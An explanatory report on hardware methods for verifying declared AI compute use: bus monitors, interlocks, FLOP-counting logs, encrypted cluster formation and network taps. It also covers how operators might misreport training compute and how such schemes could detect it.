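# Monitoring bus traffic inside AI accelerators to verify declared compute use

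## Compute declarations and the hardware that carries an accelerator's traffic

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of the work of training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind. Buses are shared wiring inside and around every accelerator that carries commands, memory addresses and data. Here, "bus" also includes on-chip networks and the links between chips. A bus monitor is a small circuit that observes this traffic and compares it with a set of rules, a reference or a description of the expected traffic.

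Researchers in AI governance have proposed monitoring bus traffic inside AI accelerators to check compute declarations. A declaration is an operator's statement of what its accelerators computed, for example how many operations they performed and whether the work was training or inference (running a finished model). The usual unit for counting operations is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or addition.

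### Why operators declare compute

The European Union's AI Act attaches legal duties to training compute. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so counts as a model with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or expecting to reach it, and must document the estimated compute and how it was calculated. The Commission's guidelines use a much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, as part of the test for whether a model is general-purpose at all. The Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

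Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). If each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, roughly 40% of its peak at 16-bit precision, a cluster of that size passes the European threshold in about eighteen days.

The United States had a federal rule of the same type for little more than a year. Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). A new administration revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the European and American rules and Britain's voluntary scheme and found that all relied on developers' self-reported figures.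 No government had an independent technical way to check that the figures were right or that developers had disclosed every relevant training run.

A developer can misreport its compute use without hiding any hardware. Petrie and Aarne describe a developer that claims its own data centre spends 80% of its compute on inference and 20% on training, when the whole facility is working on one large training run. This understates training compute fivefold, so a run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be recorded as 8 × 10²⁴ and fall below the European threshold. A developer could also report successive stages of a single training run as several unrelated runs.

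Verification matters more under a treaty, because the party making the declaration may be a state. The proposals that Ansari surveys include an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a "Global Compute Pause Button" with technical caps on FLOP. All of them depend on measuring devices that nobody has yet built to the standard a treaty would need. The argument for building these devices rests mostly on mutual suspicion. A state that limits its own AI development while a rival secretly continues has weakened itself and may have done little to reduce the danger. O'Gara and colleagues describe the same dynamic among companies, each speeding up because it suspects the others of breaking the rules.

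### Prover and Verifier

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows two terms from computer security for the parties. The Prover operates the chips and makes the declaration, which may be false, and the Verifier checks it. Domestically, the Prover might be a company and the Verifier a regulator. Under a treaty, the Prover might be a government answering for the companies on its territory.

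In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the Prover declares which large clusters it owns and what it used them for. The declaration of use includes model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training and usage data, training code, and any intermediate results the checks require. Since much of this is a developer's most valuable property, Baker and colleagues want the checks to run inside equipment that both parties trust and that reveals little more than a verdict. They limit the scheme to large-scale use, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months.

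The Verifier must then establish that the declared work is as described and within the rules, and that there is no undeclared work. Baker and colleagues split these two goals into the following four labelled subgoals.

- **1.A** The Prover really did the training, inference or other work that it declared.
- **1.B** The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
- **2.A** The declared clusters did no large-scale work beyond what the Prover declared.
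- **2.B** The Prover has no undeclared clusters.

If all four hold, the Prover cannot have broken the rules on a large scale. A Prover who wants to cheat needs only one gap and will presumably pick the subgoal with the lowest chance of detection, so the weakest check roughly sets the strength of the whole regime. (Only roughly: Baker and colleagues point out that a Prover could also spread small violations over several subgoals.)

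Bus monitors are relevant to 1.A and 2.A. They do not help against a secret data centre whose chips have no monitors, which is a matter for inspectors, chip registries and intelligence agencies. Traffic data alone is also not enough to determine whether a model is too dangerous to release.

### One operation, bus by bus

What a monitor could observe depends on the route that work takes through the chip. Consider a single matrix multiplication on an H100.

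The work begins on the host, an ordinary processor in the same server. A developer's program, typically written in a framework such as PyTorch, requests a matrix multiplication, and the framework or a library it uses selects a kernel, a program that makes the accelerator perform one operation. Nvidia's driver supplies the kernel as machine instructions, which the host loads into the accelerator's memory once, over a bus called PCIe. After that, the host sends only short commands that give the kernel's location and the addresses and sizes of the matrices. A monitor on PCIe that missed the original loading would therefore record that a kernel ran but have no copy of its instructions.

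On the accelerator, control logic receives the command, divides the multiplication into small tiles and distributes them among the chip's processing blocks. Each block sends requests for the data it needs over the on-chip network to a shared cache. Requests for data not in the cache continue to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the chip that holds the weights and working data. The data return by the same route to small memories next to the arithmetic units, which multiply and add. The results then travel back across the on-chip network to the cache and HBM.

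The data may stay in HBM for the next kernel or leave the accelerator. NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs, carries them to other accelerators in the same server or rack. Data for more distant machines go over PCIe to a network card and then onto the data centre's network.

These buses differ widely in bandwidth. On the H100, HBM has more than twenty times the bandwidth of PCIe. Petrie and Aarne give figures of about 3 terabytes a second for HBM, 900 gigabytes a second for NVLink and 128 gigabytes a second for PCIe. Cisco's datasheet has the same numbers for NVLink and PCIe, but 3.35 terabytes a second for HBM. Bandwidth is also rising. According to GIGABYTE, a newer rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs offers up to 576 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and 130 terabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth, or 8 and 1.8 terabytes a second per GPU.

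The arithmetic crosses none of these buses. Multiplying two square matrices with *n* rows and columns takes about 2*n*³ operations, since each of the *n*² results needs *n* multiplications and nearly as many additions. With *n* = 8,192, that is 1.1 × 10¹² operations, which take an H100 about a millisecond at its peak 16-bit rate. At two bytes a number, each matrix occupies 134 megabytes, so reading two matrices and writing one moves at least 400 megabytes through the memory system. The command that starts this work is much smaller; Petrie and Aarne put the description of a kernel at about a kilobyte. A monitor on the command path could not confirm that the chip carried out the command. A monitor on the memory path could record the operands and the product, at a much higher data rate, but a verifier would still have to infer the trillion operations in between.

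### How training differs from inference

Training and inference both consist largely of matrix multiplications, and a single kernel from one can look just like a kernel from the other. They differ in that training updates the weights.

During inference, the accelerator reads the weights and combines them with an input to produce an output, without changing the weights. A language model generating text still writes a lot to memory, because it keeps a growing store of intermediate results for each conversation, but none of these writes go to the weights.

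Each training cycle starts with the same forward pass through the model. The program then measures the error in the output and works backwards through the model to compute a gradient for each weight, which measures how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. An optimiser uses these gradients to adjust all the weights. The cycle may repeat hundreds of thousands of times, each time with fresh data. Most optimisers also carry information, called the optimiser state, from one cycle to the next. Adam, a very common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight.

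By a standard rule of thumb, the forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the backward pass takes about 4. Training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens therefore takes roughly 6*ND* FLOP, while inference takes about 2*N* FLOP per token. Training the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights, passes 10²⁵ FLOP after about 4 trillion tokens.

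Memory use differs even more. At two bytes a weight, the 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on eleven H100s of 80 gigabytes each. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes a weight to store the weight itself, a more precise master copy, its gradient and Adam's two averages. That comes to nearly 6.5 terabytes, which fills 81 H100s before any working data is stored. When groups of accelerators hold copies of the model and process different data, they must also combine their gradients at every update, which sends a regular burst of traffic over NVLink and the network.

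So training should show up on the buses as repeated writes to the memory that holds the weights and regular exchanges of gradients between chips. These patterns are only tendencies, and a Prover with something to hide would try to disguise them. Some honest workloads also mix training and inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, which looks like inference on the bus, and the developer then uses scores for those answers to update the weights. The rule has to specify whether those generated tokens count as training compute, because measurement can't settle it.

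### Where bus monitors come from, and what GPUs record today

The bus monitor comes from security work on systems-on-chip, the single chips in phones, cars and industrial equipment that combine processor cores, memory controllers, radios and other blocks on shared wiring. Designers often license these blocks from several suppliers and cannot inspect every one closely. A block might have a bug, or it might contain a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to the design. In both cases, much of the harm it can do to other blocks happens through bus transactions, such as reading an address that belongs to another block. A monitor can detect such a transaction without any information about the block's internals.

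Verifying a compute declaration is harder than detecting a forbidden transaction on a system-on-chip, which is wrong in itself. Every transaction on an accelerator may be ordinary, and the dispute is over what they add up to. Petrie and Aarne note that an accelerator examined in isolation may appear to be doing only standard matrix multiplications. This is one reason why one version of their proposal, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), puts a component called an interlock on the accelerator's main data path.

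Today's commercial GPUs record their own activity. Ansari, drawing on an earlier RAND analysis, lists counters in the H100 for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, NVLink and PCIe bandwidth, and power. But Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, and they can be accessed through the chip's firmware. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a privileged host (software with full control of the server) can reset, forge or suppress such counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log. They take this as their premise and do not test it in the paper. If they are right, this nearly disqualifies the counters for verification, because the Prover owns the host.

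Confidential computing comes closest to providing a trustworthy record. In this mode, the hardware encrypts a workload's data and signs a statement of the software it has loaded. Monfared and colleagues object that researchers have already broken Nvidia's version cheaply, and that Nvidia excludes advanced physical attacks from what the mode is meant to withstand. Petrie and Aarne observe that signed records make it harder to falsify an account of a workload but do not prevent the operator from running other software without them. Better engineering of the mode would not close this gap. Signed records therefore help with subgoal 1.A but leave 2.A open.

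Purpose-built hardware is years away. Ansari rates on-chip metering of FLOP as still needing research and development, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would then take 4 more years for enough of the new chips to be in use. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought that adding components to existing accelerators or updating their firmware could allow deployment within 2 to 4 years, if integration with current hardware proved straightforward.

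## Writing a declaration that traffic can confirm or contradict

A monitor can test a declaration only if the declaration implies something about the traffic. A statement such as "this cluster spent 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on training in March" implies very little, because many patterns of commands, memory accesses and network messages would fit it, including those of a run five times as large. The Prover has to give enough detail that some possible traffic would contradict the declaration. How much detail is enough depends on what the Verifier wants to know.

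### Three grades of claim

O'Gara and colleagues divide the claims that hardware might verify into compute accounting, workload classification and detailed workload verification.

Compute accounting is about quantity, such as the number of operations in a training run. The evidence is a reading from an on-chip meter, which might count clock cycles or some other sign of activity. The chip signs the reading with a private key, and the Verifier uses the matching public key to confirm which device it came from. The signature doesn't make the meter accurate, and O'Gara and colleagues list meter tampering among the likely attacks.

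To classify a workload, the Verifier has to distinguish AI work from other work, and pre-training from later improvement of a model and from deployment. It looks at how many accelerators work together, whether they run steadily near peak throughput, and what their messages show about how the developer split the model across chips. A Prover can obscure this pattern with irrelevant computation, or divide the work among several data centres so that none of them shows all of it.

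Detailed verification covers questions such as whether the training data included material on building weapons, or whether the developer ran a particular safety evaluation. It requires access to the data and code, so the Verifier needs a protected environment where it can run checks without taking any data or code away. In large runs, many accelerators receive only intermediate results from other accelerators and never the input data, so the Verifier also has to know which chips to examine.

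Bus traffic is better evidence for some of these claims than for others. The type of workload has visible effects on memory and network traffic. Training data and weights cross the buses, but a monitor would have to copy and identify them. Traffic gives the least direct evidence of total compute, which the European threshold regulates, because the arithmetic itself doesn't cross a bus.

### Labelling the weights and the data

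Baker and colleagues propose that whenever the Prover loads a workload onto a cluster, it declare in a fixed format whether the workload is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the model weights, training data and user data. The code needs no separate declaration, because loading it counts as declaring it. System software on the chips then checks the declaration against the code and data as the job runs, and the chips sign a certificate of how they produced the result. The scheme depends on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, since otherwise the Prover could replace the software that does the checking.

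Baker and colleagues designed these certificates for software on the accelerator, but the labels would also help a bus monitor interpret traffic. A memory transaction consists of an address, a direction (read or write) and some data. Without labels, a write could be a weight update, part of a stored conversation or scratch work. If the Prover has declared inference and labelled a range of addresses as weights, any write to that range after loading contradicts the declaration. If the Prover has declared training, the optimiser should rewrite the range at every update. Where several groups of accelerators train copies of the model, they should exchange gradients, in an operation called an all-reduce, before each rewrite. Baker and colleagues suggest using this exchange to check which data are really the weights.

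The labels have to cover all the memory. A Prover who declares inference on the 405-billion-weight Llama 3 model could leave the 810 gigabytes of declared weights untouched and train a second copy in memory labelled as working data. The Prover would have to pass off nearly 6.5 terabytes of training state as working data, which is conspicuous on a small cluster but less so on a large one that stores thousands of conversations. Some fine-tuning methods also freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones, so a monitor that watched only the range holding the original weights would miss the training. Programs use virtual addresses, which the chip translates into physical ones before they reach memory, so a monitor on the memory bus would need the translation as well as the labels.

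Baker and colleagues also warn against assuming that whatever enters a cluster is training data and whatever leaves it is the trained model. A cluster can generate its own training data, and a Prover could encode forbidden weights in harmless-looking output. They therefore want records of activity inside the cluster.

A Prover could also discard an inconvenient certificate. The remedies Baker and colleagues list include a counter on the chip that can only go up, which would show how many certificates the Verifier should have received, and a licence that limits the chip's functions until someone confirms receipt. Rogue chips without the certificate software could still join the cluster and exchange data unrecorded, so compliant chips would have to check their neighbours' credentials. Baker and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to do the central step for monitors outside the chip, which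 is to show from logged kernels and data that a cluster ran the declared code and nothing else.

### Declaring operations in advance or as they run

Labels give the location of the weights but not what the chip does with them. Petrie and Aarne propose a more detailed declaration called a compute graph, an ordered list of the operations and data transfers that produced each block of data. A typical entry would record a matrix multiplication and the dimensions and number format of its inputs and output.

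In a static declaration, the Prover supplies the whole graph before the job starts. The guarantee processor (the auditable processor in the FlexHEG proposal) can check the graph against the rules in advance, and a monitor can then compare the traffic with the complete graph. PyTorch and CUDA Graphs, Nvidia's tool for recording and replaying a sequence of kernels, can already produce such graphs. A static graph suits a fixed number of inference steps on a dense network, in which every token passes through all the weights.

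A declaration that lists the size of every operation and transfer in advance does not suit a mixture-of-experts model. Some of the model's layers consist of many separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. If a batch has 8,000 tokens and the router sends each one to 2 of 64 experts, the average expert receives 250 tokens, but one might receive 100 and another 900, and the next batch will be different. The routing depends on values that the chip computed a moment earlier. It determines the sizes of the matrix multiplications and how much data goes to the accelerator that holds each expert, so a developer can't list these in advance. A developer could give every expert a fixed number of slots and pad the empty ones, but this wastes computation, and any tokens beyond the limit are not processed by that expert. A declaration loose enough to allow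 every possible routing would also allow a lot of other traffic. Ordinary text generation has a milder form of the same problem, because the length of an answer isn't known until the model finishes generating it.

In a dynamic declaration, the Prover declares each operation as it happens. The system checks the entry, adds it to a log, and periodically tests the accumulated graph against the rules. The log records only the operations that took place, so it can omit branches the program did not take. Dynamic declaration also avoids a limit on static checking. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much this limit matters for accelerator workloads.

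With dynamic logging, a prohibited run may be well under way before the graph reveals it. If the Prover is allowed to declare an operation after running it, it can tailor the declaration to the traffic the monitor has already recorded, but if it has to declare first, the chip may sit waiting. Petrie and Aarne warn that badly timed checks could create vulnerabilities, and that banning operations which are hard to check could slow developers down. They still recommend dynamic logging as the main target for ambitious research. The two forms could also be combined, with the Prover declaring the fixed structure in advance and only the routed sizes at run time. In the example above, those sizes must add up to 16,000 in every expert layer.

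A log entry may still be false. If the Verifier trusts the accelerator to follow its instructions, reading the kernels is enough to check it. Otherwise, the guarantee processor can recompute randomly chosen parts of the results.

### Why bytes do not give the number of operations

A Verifier needs the list of operations because it cannot infer compute from the volume of traffic alone. Even for a single matrix multiplication, that volume depends on how often the chip reuses data after fetching it.

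Take two square matrices with *n* = 8,192, as before. The chip computes the result in square tiles of width *b*. For each tile it needs *b* rows of one matrix and *b* columns of the other, which is 2*bn* numbers. There are (*n*/*b*)² tiles, so the reads come to 2*n*³/*b* numbers, and writing the result adds *n*² more. At two bytes a number:

bytes moved = 4*n*³/*b* + 2*n*²

A wider tile gets more use out of each number that the chip fetches.

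| Tile width | Operations | Bytes moved | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 17.3 GB | about 64 |
| 1,024 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 2.3 GB | about 480 |

The operations are identical, but the traffic differs by a factor of more than seven. These figures assume that the chip fetches every strip from HBM each time it is needed. In practice, the chip's cache would supply some of the strips, so HBM traffic would also depend on what the cache held.

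A Prover could exploit this. At 3 terabytes a second, an H100 takes about 5.8 milliseconds to move 17.3 gigabytes. In that time, the chip running at its peak rate could do the multiplication five times with the wide tile, moving 11.4 gigabytes in total. The Prover could then add 5.9 gigabytes of pointless reads and declare one multiplication with the narrow tile. The bytes moved and the elapsed time would match the declaration, but the declared operation count would be one fifth of the actual count.

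Byte counts are more useful when the declaration specifies the kernel, the matrix sizes and the tile width. The Verifier can then calculate the number of operations as 2*n*³ and the expected traffic from the formula. If the monitor records a different amount of traffic, the declaration is wrong. Even if the amounts match, the Verifier still needs evidence that the declared kernel ran.

### Counting FLOP across many accelerators

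Petrie and Aarne developed a method for counting the FLOP used to train a model on many chips. The method assumes that the interlock on each accelerator has a running count of local operations, obtained from performance counters, from the kernel code or by estimating from power use. It then determines which accelerators' work could have influenced a given result.

1. The operator switches each accelerator off for long enough to erase its memory, then switches it on again.
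2. The interlock creates a new session ID for its accelerator and sets that session's count to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another accelerator, the interlock puts its entire log in front of the data. The log lists every session that could have contributed so far, with a count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sessions that are new to it. For sessions it already lists, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

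The total for any result is the sum of the entries in the log. Each accelerator needs a separate entry because data often return to an accelerator that has already processed them. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each interlock kept only one total, B's message would report 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again to get 5,000. With separate entries, B's message lists A at 2,000 and B at 1,000. A already has its own entry, so it adds only B's and gets the correct total of 3,000.

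Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log covering a million sources would take about 30 megabytes, at 16 bytes per ID and 12 per count. That is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. On some networks, intermediate nodes could shorten the log further by summarising groups of counts.

When an accelerator streams its output, it may continue computing after the interlock has sent the log and while the data are still leaving. Petrie and Aarne would have the interlock add an allowance for this work in advance and stop the stream if the accelerator exceeds it. The interlock would also hold back incoming data until the stream ended, so that new results could not enter a message whose log was already fixed. The error does not build up, because receivers keep the highest count for each session rather than adding the counts.

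The method counts all work that could have contributed to the model, whether or not it did. If an accelerator serves customers for a week and then joins a training run without a restart, that week's operations count toward the model's total, so operators would have a reason to restart chips between jobs. Petrie and Aarne concede that the method may also undercount by missing work on messages that an accelerator never sends, such as failed attempts at generating reasoning examples for training. Discarding those failures improves the remaining data, so the missing work does affect the model.

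When a result leaves the cluster, a signed copy of the log can go with it, so anyone who later combines several results can remove the overlaps. The Verifier may not need to see the full log. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) envisage guarantee processors that combine the detailed records into a broader claim, for instance that a model took less than a given number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure.

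### Results brought in as outside data

The weak point of the count is data from outside the monitored cluster, which arrive without a log. A Prover could train a model to just below a limit, export the weights, restart the accelerators and reload the weights as "training data". The count for the new run would begin at zero. Two clusters could also work on one model in parallel and exchange results disguised as data. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP laundering and suggest several ways to limit it.

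One is an audit, for which the interlock logs a hash of the incoming data (a short fingerprint that changes if the data change). An auditor who has inspected the same data, perhaps by tracing a random sample to its sources, later confirms that people produced them. This standard is hard to meet now that developers deliberately train on text written by models. For such text, Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover hand over the program that generated it, though they note that a Prover could also write that program dishonestly.

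Another remedy is to delay the use of outside data. The auditor need only confirm having seen the hash some months earlier, or the Prover could point to it in the history of a public blockchain. Petrie and Aarne describe a system that halts every workload at 10²⁶ FLOP and makes outside data wait three months. They calculate that reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would require ten restarts and at least 30 months, but ten runs have only nine gaps between them, so 27 months plus the computing time is more accurate. A delay of a few seconds might be enough against clusters working in parallel, because they have to exchange results constantly.

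Messages from users can't be audited in advance or held for three months, so neither remedy suits them. Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of unexplained data through and log the running total. This limits the transfer of weights more effectively than the transfer of text. At one gigabyte a day, the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3 weights would take more than two years to enter. A billion tokens of text written by another model, at about four bytes a token, would take four days, and that text can pass on a useful part of what the other model learned.

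### Accounting for unexplained chip time

A count for each model cannot show that the Prover has declared every model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an alternative in which the operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, the Verifier confirms as much of it as possible, and the operator then argues that too little chip time remains for a prohibited run.

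Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second have a capacity of 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 30 days. If the Verifier can confirm uses for 95% of that capacity, 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP remain unexplained. A Prover who put all of the unexplained compute into one hidden run each month would need about eight months to accumulate 10²⁵ FLOP.

The Verifier therefore has to add up the unexplained time from month to month, because a share that is harmless in any single month eventually provides enough compute for a violation. The acceptable share also shrinks as clusters grow. With 100,000 chips, 5% is enough for 10²⁵ FLOP in about 23 days, and the Verifier would have to reduce the share to 0.5% to extend that to eight months again. Five hundred well-connected chips unexplained for a whole month are more worrying than the same number of chip-hours scattered in short gaps, so the registry should list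 the chips and times involved as well as the totals.

These figures use peak capacity, which real jobs do not reach. Baker and colleagues put utilisation anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the software. In one of their methods, the Verifier converts declared operations into chip-hours using an assumed utilisation:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

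The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. The 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the Verifier has confirmed a training run of 10²⁵ operations and assumes 40% utilisation, the run accounts for 6.9 million chip-hours, or 96% of the total. If the Prover actually achieved 50%, the run took only 5.6 million, and the difference would let a hidden run perform 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations a month, enough to reach 10²⁵ in four months. Baker and colleagues advise assuming a high utilisation for this reason. But if the Verifier assumes 50% and an honest operator manages only 40%, the same run accounts for just 77% of the chip-hours, and the operator comes under suspicion for being inefficient.

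Training programs often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later, which can create another gap between declared and performed operations. In Scher and Thiergart's example, an operator declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A Prover who claimed this much recomputation but skipped it could use 5 × 10²⁴ operations for something else. The claim ought to be questioned anyway, because repeating the entire forward pass adds 2 FLOP per weight and token to the usual 6, an increase of a third, not the half claimed here. A declaration should give both the number of operations the model requires and the number the chips performed. If it also lists the individual operations, it will include the repeated kernels, and a monitor can look for their traffic.

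The Prover can also fill the registry with work that never took place. Baker and colleagues mention that it could declare the same job several times, or submit code with unused computations that the chips never ran. Idle time is easier to check, since a chip that receives no commands and barely uses its memory cannot be doing much training.

Scher and Thiergart point out that a monitor can check some claims without estimating how efficiently the chips were working, because the claims concern what the chips could not have done. For example, an operator might divide its chips into pods of 128, with fast links inside each pod and much slower links between pods. The slow links could carry the text that goes in and out during inference, but not the gradients of a large training run, so a monitor would only need to measure the traffic leaving each pod. Limits this strict might also block legitimate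 inference with images or video, and Scher and Thiergart expect them to become less effective as developers learn to train over slower connections.

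## Choosing where the monitor sits and what it sees

A monitor that detects writes to declared weights needs access to memory transactions, while one that measures the traffic leaving a pod of chips only needs access to a cable. In general, a monitor closer to the arithmetic records more detail, but it also has to handle more data and is harder to add to an existing chip.

| Position | Visible | Hidden | On existing chips? |
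|---|---|---|---|
| Between the bus and the control logic | Kernels, the addresses and sizes sent with them, timing | Contents of the data; whether the chip obeyed | Only through firmware signed by the manufacturer |
| HBM interface | Addresses, reads and writes, contents, volume, timing | Work in caches and registers | Not for traffic; a PCIe device can sample the contents |
| Chip's edge | Everything entering and leaving, with volume and timing | HBM and on-chip traffic | Mostly no |
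| Network card | Messages to other racks, with volume and timing | NVLink and on-chip traffic | Yes, by replacing the card |
| Cables outside the server | Messages, stored data or user requests, depending on the cable | Everything inside the server, and often the rack | Yes for optical fibre, with difficulty for copper |

### Positions on the chip and in the server

A monitor between the bus and the control logic records each kernel as it arrives, along with the addresses and sizes of the matrices. Little data passes this point. Petrie and Aarne estimate ten kernels a second per accelerator, or about 10 kilobytes a second, which is a gigabyte a second for 100,000 accelerators. Ten a second looks low for a chip that can finish a large matrix multiplication in about a millisecond, but a monitor on a single chip could easily handle a hundred times as many. However, the Verifier has to trust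 the accelerator to carry out the commands it receives.

Adding a separate monitoring circuit to the die would require a new chip design. The alternative is to write new firmware for processors already there. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processors on each GPU, and one of them has access to the whole chip, including the memory controllers. But Nvidia would have to sign the firmware, and outside auditors would struggle to confirm what code on a proprietary chip does.

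The HBM interface is the best place to check labelled weights, because reads and writes to their addresses are visible there, but it also carries the most traffic. Petrie and Aarne suggest building the monitoring logic into the memory itself. Samsung and other manufacturers are already trying to add processors to HBM. All leading accelerators use HBM, so a design for memory would transfer between them more easily than one for a particular chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) also lists traffic-monitoring memory chiplets among the proposed on-chip mechanisms. Building monitors into memory would not help with chips already in use, because their HBM is sealed in the same package as the processor.

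A device in a spare PCIe slot could still read the contents of HBM, since Nvidia supports direct memory access by other companies' hardware. But it would only sample the memory, not observe the traffic. Copying an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory over a 128-gigabyte-a-second link takes more than 0.6 seconds, long enough for the chip to overwrite that memory more than twenty times. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated Prover might fake the readings, which pass through several other components. When they wrote, Nvidia's confidential computing mode also blocked such access. The server's management module, which operators can easily replace, is also off the main data path and has the same weakness.

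A monitor at the chip's edge covers NVLink and PCIe. It can capture kernels and input data entering the chip and gradients leaving it, but not traffic between the processing blocks and HBM.

The network card carries all traffic bound for other racks. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 handles up to 800 gigabits a second, and a card can also read HBM by direct memory access. Operators can replace it with another company's card, as Amazon does in its version of the NVL72, Nvidia's rack of 72 GPUs. For these reasons, Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising component for third parties to modify. But GPUs in the same rack exchange data over NVLink, and that traffic never reaches the card.

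### Taps on the cables

A network tap copies traffic from a cable without changing the accelerator. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses taps as its default source of evidence, partly because its design does not need chips that both sides trust.

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) compares what different cables would reveal. Cables between the data centre and the outside world carry users' requests, training scripts and finished outputs. Storage cables carry training data, along with model weights whenever the developer loads or saves a model. Cables between accelerators carry gradients and intermediate results.

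The outside connection is the easiest to tap because it carries little data. In Cankaya's example, a unit of 256 GPUs generates 385,000 tokens a second. At 250 bytes a token, most of it formatting, the unit sends out 0.77 gigabits a second. At that rate, a data centre of 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 gigabits a second. Cankaya estimates that even with 100 times as much traffic, the tap hardware would cost $885,000, about 0.01% of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

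With so little traffic, an active tap is practical. This device receives the data, holds them briefly and sends them on, removing timing patterns and spare header fields that a Prover could use to smuggle information out. Cankaya guesses that about 100 bits a second might still get through. At that rate, smuggling out the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3 weights would take about 2,000 years, but a short experimental result could get out in seconds. Cankaya calls this covert capacity the most important unknown in deciding whether taps on the outside connection are enough. The estimate still needs testing on real traffic.

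Inside the data centre, delays matter more, so Cankaya prefers passive taps. An optical splitter diverts some of the light in a fibre to a recorder and lets the rest continue. Accelerators exchange far too much traffic to record in full, so the tap would take random samples, at an estimated 0.2–1.5% of the data centre's total cost. Splitting weakens the signal, and Cankaya does not settle whether all the links have enough light to spare.

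Copper cables can't be split this way, and they are common inside racks, where GPUs exchange the most data. A tap on copper would have to decode the electrical signal and resend it, adding roughly 60 nanoseconds or more each time. The alternative is to copy the data inside a switch. Both methods need a hardware vendor's cooperation.

Stock exchanges and financial regulators already use taps to timestamp trades at up to 400 gigabits a second, and the German stock exchange has dozens of them. The taps are built from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture.

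### The interlock

All these taps leave the accelerator unchanged. Petrie and Aarne's interlock goes further, because all data and instructions must pass through it to enter the accelerator. Data pass through a buffer that the guarantee processor can read, and the interlock can stop traffic that breaks a rule. Engineers could build the interlock into the accelerator die, a neighbouring chiplet or the HBM, or make it a separate relay or switch on the network. An earlier memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), described a narrower version in which executable instructions would pass through a "compliance processor" before loading.

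The main argument for this position is that the Verifier can treat the accelerator as a black box. The interlock records what goes in and what comes out, so its designers don't need to know as much about the accelerator's internals or trust them as much. They could adapt the interlock to a new accelerator faster, and chip companies would have to share fewer secrets. The interlock also shows how data move between accelerators.

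Petrie and Aarne's method needs a FLOP count from each accelerator, and the black box is limited in its ability to count operations. Performance counters and kernel code are useful only if the Verifier trusts the accelerator to some extent, and power use gives only an approximate count.

To show which accelerators are working together, the interlocks also control the encryption between them. Petrie and Aarne call the procedure encrypted cluster formation.

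1. The operator declares which devices may send data to which others, giving each device's ID.
2. Each guarantee processor picks out the devices to which its own accelerator will send data.
3. It obtains their public keys from an outside authority, which must approve the connections and may limit their bandwidth or duration. In a decentralised version, it looks up the keys in a local table.
4. It generates a random session key for its outgoing data.
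5. It encrypts that session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and may check that the sender has approval.
7. They load the key into the hardware that decrypts incoming data.

An accelerator outside the declared cluster never receives a key, so it cannot read the traffic even if someone connects it to the cable. If an outside authority has to approve the connections, it learns how each cluster is connected before the work starts.

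Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, since AI workloads often send the same data to many accelerators. An attacker who breaks into one device can therefore use the keys stored there to read or forge messages from every accelerator that sends data to it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a record of past messages with their private keys, which recipients don't have, to expose forgeries. Switches that add gradients in transit would also have to take part in the scheme, because they cannot add encrypted numbers.

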